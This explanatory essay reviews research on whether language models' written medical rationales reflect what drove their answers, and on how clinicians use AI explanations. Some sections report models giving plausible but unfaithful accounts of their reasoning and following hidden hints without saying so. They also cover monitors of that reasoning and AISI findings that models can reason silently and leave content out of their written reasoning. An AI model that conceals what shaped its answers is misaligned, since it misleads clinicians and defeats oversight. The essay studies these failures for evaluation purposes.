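A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To choose each token, it passes the question and everything it has written so far through many layers of arithmetic. The layers produce long lists of numbers, and almost none of this appears in the text. When the model comes to write its final answer, it can draw on its written steps, but it can also draw directly on the question. The probability of answer *a* to question *q* is

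$$P(a\mid q)=\sum_r P(r\mid q)\,P(a\mid q,r)$$

where *r* is any rationale the model might write first. Suppose a model gives "sepsis" a probability of 0.95 whatever *r* contains. The rationale then has no effect on the answer, however sensible it sounds. If the probability falls to 0.30 when *r* contains a wrong step, the text does matter.

A model's written rationale can influence its answer and still omit what shaped the rationale. For example, if a patient's record includes a note that a colleague suspects sepsis, the note may lead the model to write a one-sided argument for sepsis and base its answer on that argument without mentioning the note. Some systems write the answer before the reasons, so the reasons cannot have influenced the answer.

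Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, while it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, its reply described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. The sum was right and the description was plausible, so a reader could not have found the discrepancy from the text alone.

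Hospitals can't trace the internals of a commercial model in this way. Researchers without access to the internals have to change the input or the written reasoning and run the model again. They can remove a fact that the model cites, edit the case, corrupt the reasoning, or add a misleading hint and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

### Removing a fact from the case

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* tested six models on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered and cited clinical concepts as the basis for its answer. Researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. A model's score is the share of its cited concepts whose removal changed the answer.

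One question described a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single great vessel leaving the heart. Her mother had been exposed to lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. The task was to choose what further tests would most likely find. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, which comes from a missing piece of chromosome 22, and therefore chose low parathyroid hormone. It cited five concepts: the abnormal features, the heart defect, the mother's substance use, DiGeorge syndrome and low parathyroid function.

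Removing the jaw and palate from the question did not change the answer, so the researchers counted that concept as unused. When they removed the heart defect, the model switched its answer to the "double bubble" sign, which indicates a blocked bowel, so they counted the heart defect as necessary. The mother's substance use was unused and the last two concepts were necessary. Three of the five concepts were therefore necessary, for a score of 0.60.

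The last two items are odd ones to test because neither is a finding that the model could have read in the case. DiGeorge syndrome is the model's diagnosis, and low parathyroid function is practically the answer. If only the three findings were counted, the score would be 1/3.

Across all models and questions, 23.3% of cited concepts were necessary. The share was 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for wrong ones. The researchers conclude that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and add plausible clinical language afterwards.

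Another test in the same study suggests a duller explanation for part of this. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword every question in three ways while keeping the clinical details. Rewording should not change an answer, but one of the three versions of the newborn's case moved GPT-4o-mini's own answer to a deletion on chromosome 5. The study's averages allow a comparison:

| Model | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording |
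|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32-billion-parameter version) | 33% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 10% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |

For three of the six models, removing a supposed reason changed the answer no more often than rewording the question did. The comparison is rough, because rewording changes more of the text and may accidentally alter a detail. Still, some concepts probably counted as necessary only because the model was uncertain and would have changed its answer after almost any edit. This would also help explain why wrong answers scored higher. Scores were highest on questions where a model gave different answers when asked repeatedly.

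*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on the commercial models ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 questions from the same exam collection. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and backed each one with an exact quotation from the case. The researchers then blacked out one quoted passage at a time in the case and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. The reasoning steps themselves were never in the question, so this tests whether the model needed the evidence behind a step.

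Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, which they read as a likely sign of unfaithful reasoning. ChatGPT-5's correction rate is based on only eight questions, because it originally answered the other 92 correctly. Its accuracy fell by two percentage points, so the removals spoiled more answers than they corrected. For Claude and Gemini, the difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

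### When a case has more clues than it needs

A faithful rationale can score low on these tests when the case contains more evidence than the model needs. Suppose a model diagnoses sepsis whenever a patient has at least two of four signs, and this patient has all four. The rationale faithfully lists all four signs. Removing any one of them leaves three, so the diagnosis does not change and the rationale scores 0, the same as a rationale that listed four irrelevant facts.

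The newborn's case shows the same problem. A single great vessel leaving the heart strongly suggests DiGeorge syndrome, so a paediatrician who had considered the jaw and palate might well keep the diagnosis if those findings were removed. It would be unfair to call her mention of them a rationalisation. The mother's substance use is different because lithium in pregnancy is associated with another heart defect, which one of the wrong options described. It is hard to see how it supports GPT-4o-mini's answer, and a doctor could notice this by reading the rationale, without running any test.

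Redundancy would also lower scores on easy questions, since these tend to contain more clues that point the same way. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* reports this pattern, with MiniMax-M2.5 scoring 3.5% on easy questions and 38.2% on hard ones. The paper attributes the difference to shortcuts, but its data fit either explanation. Redundancy may also explain the 19.2% figure for symptoms, because exam cases often list several symptoms of one disease.

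Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one item at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the cited evidence matters. Removing several items together would be a better test. In the sepsis example, removing three of the four signs changes the diagnosis, while removing three irrelevant facts does not. Researchers could also remove an equal number of facts that the model did not cite. If the answer changed as often as it did when cited facts were removed, they would have much better evidence that the rationale had named the wrong facts.

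### Editing the case and the reasoning

Editing a fact, instead of removing it, lets researchers check the new rationale as well as the new answer. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, did this with 14 models and four collections of medical questions. They changed the patient's age or sex, negated a symptom, or reversed a word such as "mild" or "acute". They had the rationales for 11 of the models, which gave them 10,615 edits of these kinds to analyse:

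| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning registers the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning does not register it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The study's main result is 72.9%, but the figure varies widely between models. It was 95.9% for BioMistral-7B, partly because that model's rationales averaged only about 21 words, which left little room to mention anything. It was 50.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1 trained for reasoning. Meditron-7B had the lowest figure, 25.6%, but it answered only 24% of the questions correctly, and its answers often changed when its reasoning did not reflect the edit.

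Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, a share that includes questions they found ambiguous. Keeping the answer was therefore usually reasonable, and the 72.9% can't be read as the share of cases in which a model ignored something it should have acted on. Xu and colleagues recognise this, so they also looked at the text.

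The reasoning reflected a clinically meaningful edit in only 10.5% of cases. It counted as doing so if it mentioned the new word or, for negated symptoms, contained any negation. In a check of 150 cases, this rule rarely missed a real reference to the edit but often counted a false one. Using a language model to judge the meaning of each rationale gave a similar result, 74.3% compared with 72.9% under the rule. Neither method can identify cases where a model processed the new fact but left it out of its reasoning because it made no difference. Doctors routinely leave out such facts. For example, a good explanation of a broken wrist need not mention the patient's sex if it has no bearing on the injury.

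A rationale that contradicts the edited case is much stronger evidence than an omission. Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide as the drug that prevents acute mountain sickness. When Xu and colleagues changed "acute" to "chronic" in the question, the model chose acetazolamide again, which may be defensible, but its reasoning still discussed acute mountain sickness. Plentiful clues in the case cannot justify this error, because the reasoning misstated the question. Counting such contradictions would be more informative than counting omissions.

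The objection about spare clues also does not apply to the 16.6% of edits that changed the answer without appearing in the reasoning. In these cases, the reasoning left out something that affected the answer, though not necessarily the clinical content of the edit. Overall, the models changed their answers about as often after harmless edits as after meaningful ones, so many of these changes may reflect the same instability as in the rewording test.

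Xu and colleagues also kept the question unchanged and corrupted the model's reasoning by cutting it short, deleting a step, altering a number, swapping two steps or inserting an irrelevant sentence. The model then continued from the corrupted reasoning to an answer. The median change in accuracy across the 14 models was about zero, and 11 of them stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original accuracy. In a separate comparison, nine of the models answered without writing any reasoning. The median difference was 0.4 points in favour of answering directly, and three of the smaller models scored more than 10 points higher without reasoning.

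The damage test is weaker than it sounds because a model whose reasoning stops halfway can still read the question and write the missing steps again. The comparison with no written reasoning is stronger evidence, since these models did equally well on exam questions without writing any. Written reasoning may still influence the answer when a model does produce it.

Xu and colleagues use "decorative" in their title to mean reasoning that does not drive the final answer. To call the reasoning unfaithful, they would also need to show that it misdescribes what did drive the answer, which they say their tests do not establish. Decorative reasoning can still be useful, because a doctor can check each claim in a rationale against the patient and the guidelines, and a sound argument for a diagnosis is sound wherever it came from. She would learn whether the answer has good support, which is a justification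 in Hatherley and colleagues' sense, but little about how the model is likely to behave with the next patient. She also needs to look for facts that the rationale leaves out, because a text written to support an answer can omit the evidence against it.

### Misleading hints

The clearest evidence of unfaithful rationales comes from another experiment, in which Afolabi and colleagues added a hint, such as a statement that the correct answer was option B, to the same 100 questions. When the hint was wrong, Claude chose the suggested option in 80% of cases, ChatGPT in 74% and Gemini in 85%. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 92% to 27%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint 51% of the time, while those of the other two models almost never did.

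Redundant clues cannot explain this. The facts of the case stayed the same and only the hint was new, yet the answer usually changed and most explanations left out the hint. Mentioning the hint did not stop Claude from following it, but it would at least have warned a reader.

Afolabi and colleagues also gave the models three solved examples in which the right answer was always option B, but this cue hardly ever led them to choose B without good reason. Barez and colleagues cite an earlier experiment outside medicine in which a similar pattern lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%, with no mention of it in their reasoning. Newer models may be more resistant, or the medical questions may have been easier.

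A language model can have good reason to follow a hint. A line in an exam that gives the correct answer looks like an answer key, and a specialist's opinion in a hospital is real evidence that a junior doctor would also give weight to. The danger is that the hint's influence is invisible. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) point out in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* that a diagnostic error can pass from one progress note to the next until it reads as confirmed history. A model that picks up the error and writes a fluent argument for it appears to offer a second opinion but is repeating the original mistake.

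Linzmayer and Elhadad compared two kinds of misleading sentence on 8,627 questions. One made a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong answer, and the other only asserted that the wrong answer was correct. They tested two models that show their full reasoning, DeepSeek's R1-14B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and one that shows only its final response, GPT-5.4. On a subset of 1,153 questions, they also checked whether the model's text mentioned the misleading sentence.

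| Model | Chose the wrong answer after fabricated evidence | Chose it after a bare assertion | Response omitted the evidence | Response omitted the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The bare assertion misled every model more often than the fabricated evidence did, and the responses mentioned the assertion less often. The assertion increased how often GPT-5.4 chose the suggested answer by 71 percentage points when it seemed to come from an authority, but by only 4 when it seemed to come from the patient.

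When GPT-5.4's response did not mention the fabricated evidence, the model had chosen the wrong answer only 2% of the time, so it had mostly disregarded that evidence. The figure was 61% when the response did not mention the bare assertion. If a response leaves out a colleague's suspected diagnosis, a doctor therefore cannot assume that the model ignored it.

R1-14B and gpt-oss-120b mentioned the misleading sentence much more often in their full reasoning than in their responses, omitting it from only 2% to 19% of their reasoning texts. The explanations that Afolabi and colleagues examined were also visible responses, so ChatGPT and Gemini may have mentioned the hints in reasoning that the companies do not release. This makes no difference to the doctor, who sees only the response.

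Researchers disagree about whether an unmentioned hint makes a rationale unfaithful. A hint could draw the model's attention to a valid argument for option B, and the rationale might then give the argument that settled the answer. Barez and colleagues acknowledge a warning from Zaman and Srivastava that hint tests can overstate the problem. This is a fair point about the word "unfaithful", but the danger remains. If the hint is a colleague's note and the model would have answered differently without it, the model's agreement with that colleague is not independent, and the doctor needs to know this.

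Linzmayer and Elhadad also tested whether reasoning that never mentions a misleading sentence can still carry its influence. They took 40 rationales in which R1-14B had chosen the suggested wrong answer without mentioning the sentence. They cut each rationale off at regular points, attached the opening part to the same question without the misleading sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. Any shift towards the wrong answer had to come from the reasoning already written. The probability of the wrong answer typically reached one half 35% of the way through the text when the misleading sentence gave fabricated evidence, and 72% of the way through when it was a bare assertion.

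In these cases, the written reasoning therefore affected the model's answer, leading it to a wrong one on a question that contained nothing misleading. This is compatible with the results of Xu and colleagues, who made small changes to the reasoning and measured average accuracy, whereas Linzmayer and Elhadad transplanted long stretches from cases they had selected because the misleading sentence had a strong effect. The late rise for bare assertions is harder to interpret, because a model's answer might become fixed only near the end of any rationale, and the experiment did not include ordinary rationales for comparison.

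Hidden influence may still leave traces that software can detect. Linzmayer and Elhadad had a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, estimate from each text how likely it was that something outside the clinical evidence had influenced the answer. They set the threshold so that 5% of ordinary answers would trigger a false alarm. Given a description of typical warning signs, such as an answer that appears late and without support, the monitor caught 78% of gpt-oss-120b's misled answers when it read the model's full reasoning. When it read only the responses, it caught at most 32% for any model. The researchers wrote the description using the same data, so detection rates on new cases would probably be lower.

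Even a monitor that catches 78% of cases would be hard to use if misleading notes were rare. Suppose they change the answer in 20 of every 1,000 cases. The monitor would catch about 16 of these and raise 49 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in four would be justified. If it read only the responses, it would catch about 6, and only one alarm in nine would be justified.

### Newer models

The exact percentages in these studies are a poor guide to the systems a hospital might buy now, because many of the models tested are small or superseded. Most of the models that Xu and colleagues tested have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and their commercial models included GPT-4o, from 2024. Afolabi and colleagues used leading models from 2025. The most recent model in any of the clinical tests, GPT-5.4, resisted misleading sentences better than the two open models but still followed nearly half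 of the bare assertions.

There is little reason to expect better models to solve the problem by themselves. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report on the underlying tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

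One of these properties is that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem. The institute measured how difficult a mathematics problem a model could solve without written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while the earlier models had managed only problems that take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

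These tests used mathematics problems, and the time a student needs to solve one does not directly indicate how hard a clinical question would be. But candidates in the US medical licensing exam have about 90 seconds per question. If a model can do mathematics that takes a student 40 minutes without writing out any steps, it can probably answer most exam questions that way too. Its rationale for such an answer might be accurate, but the model would not have needed to write it to reach the answer.

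The trend appears to follow from progress in the underlying models. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), an OpenAI study, reports that models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without written steps. Later training by trial and error, and training on text from other models, can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model, but the study concludes that written reasoning will become a weaker guide as models grow more intelligent.

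Written reasoning should remain most informative where a task is too long for a model to complete without writing out intermediate steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful in such cases. In medicine, these might include reconciling years of notes from several hospitals, where a model may have to write down findings to use them later. Nobody seems to have tested this. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, found that faithfulness was the least-developed area. It identified only one clinical study that removed evidence to see whether the answer changed, and that study, by Afolabi and colleagues, used multiple-choice questions. The review's search was not exhaustive, but the other clinical experiments described here also used exam-style questions.

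A hospital can run a simple version of the hint test on its own records. It could submit a few hundred past cases twice, once with the referring doctor's suspected diagnosis and once without, and count how often the model's answer follows the suspected diagnosis when that diagnosis was wrong. Submitting some cases twice without any change would show how many of the differences are due to chance. A doctor can do much the same for a single patient by leaving out her colleague's suspicion the first time she asks the model.

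## How clinicians use explanations when the AI is right and when it is wrong

An explanation makes clinical AI safer only if the people who read it overrule more of the AI's errors without rejecting its good advice. Only experiments with people can test this, and a single accuracy figure can be very misleading about the result.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

Suppose doctors read 100 scans, and an AI tool is right about 90 of them. This table uses invented numbers to show how many scans the doctors diagnose correctly on their own, with the AI's answer, and with two kinds of explanation added to that answer.

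| | Doctors alone | With the AI's answer | With a persuasive explanation | With a revealing explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (90 scans) | 72 | 81 | 84 | 80 |
| AI wrong (10 scans) | 7 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| All 100 scans | 79 | 84 | 85 | 86 |

The persuasive explanation makes doctors follow the AI more often, whether its advice is right or wrong. The revealing explanation helps them notice errors but slightly reduces their trust in correct advice. The total number of scans doctors get right differs by only one between the two explanations. When the AI is wrong, however, doctors get one scan in ten right with the persuasive explanation and six in ten with the revealing one.

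If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the overall change in the doctors' accuracy is

$$\Delta=a\,\Delta_{\text{right}}+(1-a)\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$$

Each Δ on the right compares the same group of cases with and without help. This matters because the AI may make its mistakes on scans that doctors also find hard.

The formula also shows why a tool that helps in one hospital can do harm in another. In the table, the AI's answer raises accuracy by 10 points when it is right and lowers it by 40 when it is wrong, so the benefit disappears once *a* falls to 80%. If distribution shift cut *a* to 70% and doctors kept behaving the same way, they would get about 68 scans in 100 right with the persuasive explanation, 77 on their own, and about 80 with the revealing explanation.

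### Biased predictions in respiratory failure

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 US hospital clinicians short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease was responsible. Some of the AI predictions came from a standard model and others from deliberately biased models, such as one that favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

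| Help given | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prediction | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard prediction and heat map | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased prediction | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased prediction and heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The harm from the biased predictions was about four times as large as the benefit from the standard ones. Heat maps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. This interval is consistent with anything from a small further loss to a substantial recovery, but even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave clinicians worse off than with no AI.

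These clinicians were not radiologists, and a heat map is little help to someone unsure what the X-ray should look like. An explanation in words might help more.

### Skin diagnosis by lay people and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compares written explanations with other kinds in two large experiments. In one, 623 people without medical training each judged 12 skin photographs as showing either a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. It gave its prediction and confidence, either alone or with a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by the language model GPT-4V.

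| What lay people saw | Change when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These figures are percentage points from the preprint. For written explanations, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* gives the same results for the published study, about 13 and 21 points.

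The ranking is the same in all three columns. The more an explanation helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong, as one would expect if explanations mainly made people agree with the AI. A developer who compared overall accuracy would choose the written explanation, even though it left people worst at catching errors. On these figures, people would be more accurate with the written explanation than with the prediction alone as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

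Overall accuracy also gives equal weight to missing a melanoma and wrongly suspecting a harmless mole, though a missed melanoma may do much more harm than an unnecessary clinic visit. With AI, lay people's overall accuracy rose by 6.1 points, and their accuracy on harmless moles rose by about 11. Since half of the photographs showed melanomas, their accuracy on melanomas rose by only about one point.

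Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, lay people followed it more readily with written explanations than with heat maps or similar images, and the difference was clearest when the explanations were poor. GPT-4V rarely invented a sign that was not there. More often, it applied a vague criterion too loosely. For one harmless mole, it told readers that the two halves did not match, but a person who has never compared moles cannot judge how much mismatch is normal.

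In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, which covered a much wider range of skin diseases. The AI was right about 79% of the time. On their own, the physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy, whatever type of explanation came with them.

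The evidence for Xu and colleagues' conclusion that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors is weaker than it looks, because physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have few correct answers to lose. If the cases the AI got wrong were about as hard as the rest, accuracy on them could have fallen by at most about 11 points. The score also would not have changed if a physician replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis, even if that meant treating a lymphoma as eczema.

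A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task partly answers this objection. More students than physicians were "deferential", meaning they gave correct answers only when the AI was right. But this measure has the same weakness. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of missing both of two such cases, and would then count as deferential. Experience probably does protect physicians, but an experiment with easier cases would show this much more convincingly.

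The physicians gained the most from a prediction alone (25.8 points) and the least from a written explanation (17.7 points). The difference was not statistically significant, so it gives little reason to remove explanations from physicians' screens. With written explanations, the physicians' confidence also matched their accuracy better than it did without AI, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08. This could help a physician decide which patients to refer to a dermatologist.

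### Explanations of recommended doses

The best dose often stays uncertain, unlike a diagnosis, which eventually turns out right or wrong. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluids and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Each doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each: no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the most influential inputs.

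The AI's advice alone changed doctors' fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour, compared with 85 ml when it came with an explanation. The vasopressor results were just as close. Adding an explanation therefore did not measurably increase the advice's influence. Nobody knows the right dose for these patients, so the experiment cannot show whether the changes were improvements.

The doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5, and their ratings were unrelated to how closely they followed the explained advice. This is a serious problem for studies that evaluate explanations by questionnaire, because a doctor who calls an explanation useless may still be following the advice closely.

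*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* studied the same clinical problem using eye tracking, which does not depend on what doctors report. In a simulation suite, intensive care physicians examined mannequins representing six patients with sepsis. They spent more time looking at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but no more time looking at the explanations for the unsafe ones. They seem to have noticed from the dose itself that something was wrong, without turning to the explanation to find out what.

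In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), some of the explanations were deliberately wrong. Eight clinicians recommended insulin doses for 40 patients in three rounds, at least a week apart. They worked without AI in the first round, saw the AI's dose in the second, and saw the dose and an explanation in the third. Three specialists set the reference doses.

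| | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The reduction in error from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. Everyone also saw the three versions in the same order, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the same patients.

For ten cases, He and colleagues kept the AI's dose but shuffled the explanation so that it attached effects to the wrong inputs, without telling the clinicians. The benefit of the system shrank and in some cases reversed, and junior clinicians did worst. Because only the explanation changed, this is good evidence that its content can affect clinicians. How it affects them is less clear, because the measure of benefit combines accuracy with confidence. The score would fall if a clinician noticed that the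 explanation was nonsense and became less confident in a good dose, but also if a clinician believed it and changed the dose.

The explanations in the main experiment have a different problem, which is that they may not reflect how the model chose the dose. Doctors reviewed early versions, and engineers added constraints that pushed later ones towards accepted medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had fallen from 6 units to 3 and the blood sugar after lunch had risen. The original explanation counted these changes as a reason for less insulin, which makes no medical sense, and the constrained version counted them as a reason for more. But the constraint changed only the explanation, not the model that chose the dose. If the model had misread the rise in blood sugar, the new explanation would hide the error from the doctor, the one person in a position to catch it.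 The share of doctors' main reasons that appeared in the explanation's top ten rose from 58.6% to 80.6%, so the explanations became more plausible, but they may also have become less faithful to the model.

### Correct advice that doctors reject

Clinicians also harm patients through under-reliance, which means rejecting AI advice that is right. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, showed 50 head scans to 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees, who looked for bleeding inside the skull. Each person read every scan three times: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with both the prediction and annotations on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases, according to Yesil Science's *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (2026), which also reports that *The Lancet Digital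 Health* has published the study.

Readers lost more accuracy overall by rejecting correct advice than by following wrong advice. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. A reader who would otherwise get 80% of such scans right would get about 88% right with this help. The annotations helped most on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

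This result is compatible with the harm Jabbour and colleagues found, because when an AI is right 80% of the time, readers have four times as many chances to reject good advice as to follow bad advice. Suppose readers wrongly reject 15% of the correct advice and follow 40% of the wrong advice. Over 50 scans, they make six errors by rejecting the AI and four by following it. Rejection causes more errors in total, even though readers are more likely to err when the advice is wrong. A hospital with a less accurate AI could easily find that following the AI causes more errors than rejecting it.

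The annotations may also have worked better than most heat maps because a radiologist can check them. A mark on a scan shows her where to look, and she can usually see the bleed there. However, the annotations don't help when the AI misses a bleed, and the unmarked scan may falsely reassure her.

An earlier experiment fits this account. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) found that, when the AI's advice was correct, explanations improved the accuracy of physicians who were not specialists in reading X-rays.

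The wider evidence is growing but still weak. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images, and called this work "methodologically fragile". The review suggests that explanations using similar past cases or named medical concepts have better support than feature attributions, which more often improved clinicians' opinions of a system than their decisions. It treats any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, which would include the insulin study, with eight.

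### Why people follow wrong advice

One reason is anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust too little. If the doctor sees the sepsis score of 92 before she examines her patient, she may read slightly cold hands as a sign of failing circulation, when she would otherwise have blamed a cold room. Written explanations can strengthen the effect because they describe what the reader should see. Xu and colleagues suggest that someone who has read about an "irregular border" may look again at an ambiguous mole and find one.

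People may also take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, without examining its content. Nagendran and colleagues describe an experiment outside medicine in which good and poor explanations increased the influence of advice equally. Shuffling the insulin explanations did reduce the benefit, which suggests that this does not always hold among professionals. Clinicians who know what should raise an insulin dose can compare the explanation with what they know.

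The knowledge to check an explanation therefore matters. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu attributes the difference between his two groups to how they use explanations. Clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and test the explanation against it, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion. Lay people who deferred completely had an initial accuracy of 65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the other lay people, which suggests that those who need more help are less able to tell when it is wrong.

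Doctors need time to apply what they know. Suppose an AI is wrong in one case out of 20 and a doctor spends 15 seconds reading each explanation. She would read for five minutes per AI error, or 20 minutes per error caught if she recognises one in four. A busy doctor might reasonably stop reading the explanations. In the prescribing experiment, doctors typically took 79 seconds per patient with the AI's dose alone and 83 with the explanation. This difference could easily be due to chance, so they probably did not study the explanations closely. None of these experiments compared doctors who had more time with doctors who had less, so the size of the effect of time pressure in a crowded emergency department is unknown.

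### Learning from patients' results

Two experiments suggest that it is harder than one might expect for doctors who trust a faulty system at first to discover the fault from their patients' outcomes. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited 241 physicians online, asked them to treat a fictitious disease, and analysed the answers of the 223 who passed attention checks. An AI had labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. It gave no explanation, and the labels were meaningless. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

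In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the highly sensitive patients and 51 for the others. The correct rating for both groups was 50.

The labels looked accurate when physicians followed them. At these treatment rates, about 65% of patients labelled highly sensitive recover, compared with 48% of the others, because a larger share of the first group gets the drug. To discover that the labels were meaningless, a physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recovered at the same rate.

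In the second experiment the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 47.2 for the others, when the correct rating was zero. On average they left only six or seven of the 30 highly sensitive patients untreated, so they had little chance to see that the untreated ones recovered just as often.

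Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to a classification may be reasonable when a doctor knows nothing about the disease and has no reason to doubt the system. This seems a fair defence of the early decisions, but not of the ratings after 60 patients. In a real hospital, doctors know more about the disease, but results come later and depend on many other things, and nobody sees what would have happened under the other decision. Rules that rely on human oversight to correct an AI's errors therefore depend on a skill that individual doctors may not be able to learn on the job.

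### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The most obvious remedy for anchoring is to have clinicians record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to decide before or after seeing the AI's output. Among physicians given written explanations, the share who deferred completely to the AI was 19 percentage points higher when they saw its output first. Columbia DBMI reports that the researchers had not expected the effect to be so clear in experienced clinicians.

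In both groups, final accuracy did not depend on whether people decided first or saw the AI first. The preprint's abstract states that seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. The published abstract, listed in Stanford's *All Publications*, says only that seeing the AI first may strengthen anchoring. Deciding first probably affects whether people make their own mistakes or the AI's more than it affects the total number of mistakes.

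Deciding before seeing the AI's advice also has a drawback, because people may defend their first answer against good advice. *Calibrating Reliance* describes simulations in which over 300 medical professionals made their own decisions before seeing the AI's advice, on tasks ranging from knee scans to heart tracings. Accuracy rose by only two points on average. Appropriate reliance, a measure of how well people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, was well below 50%, and the more common failure was ignoring the AI.

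Having clinicians decide before they see the AI's answer suits tasks where following a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one, or where the AI is often wrong. It does not suit alerts used to direct nurses to patients, because the nurse has no opinion about the patient until the alert arrives.

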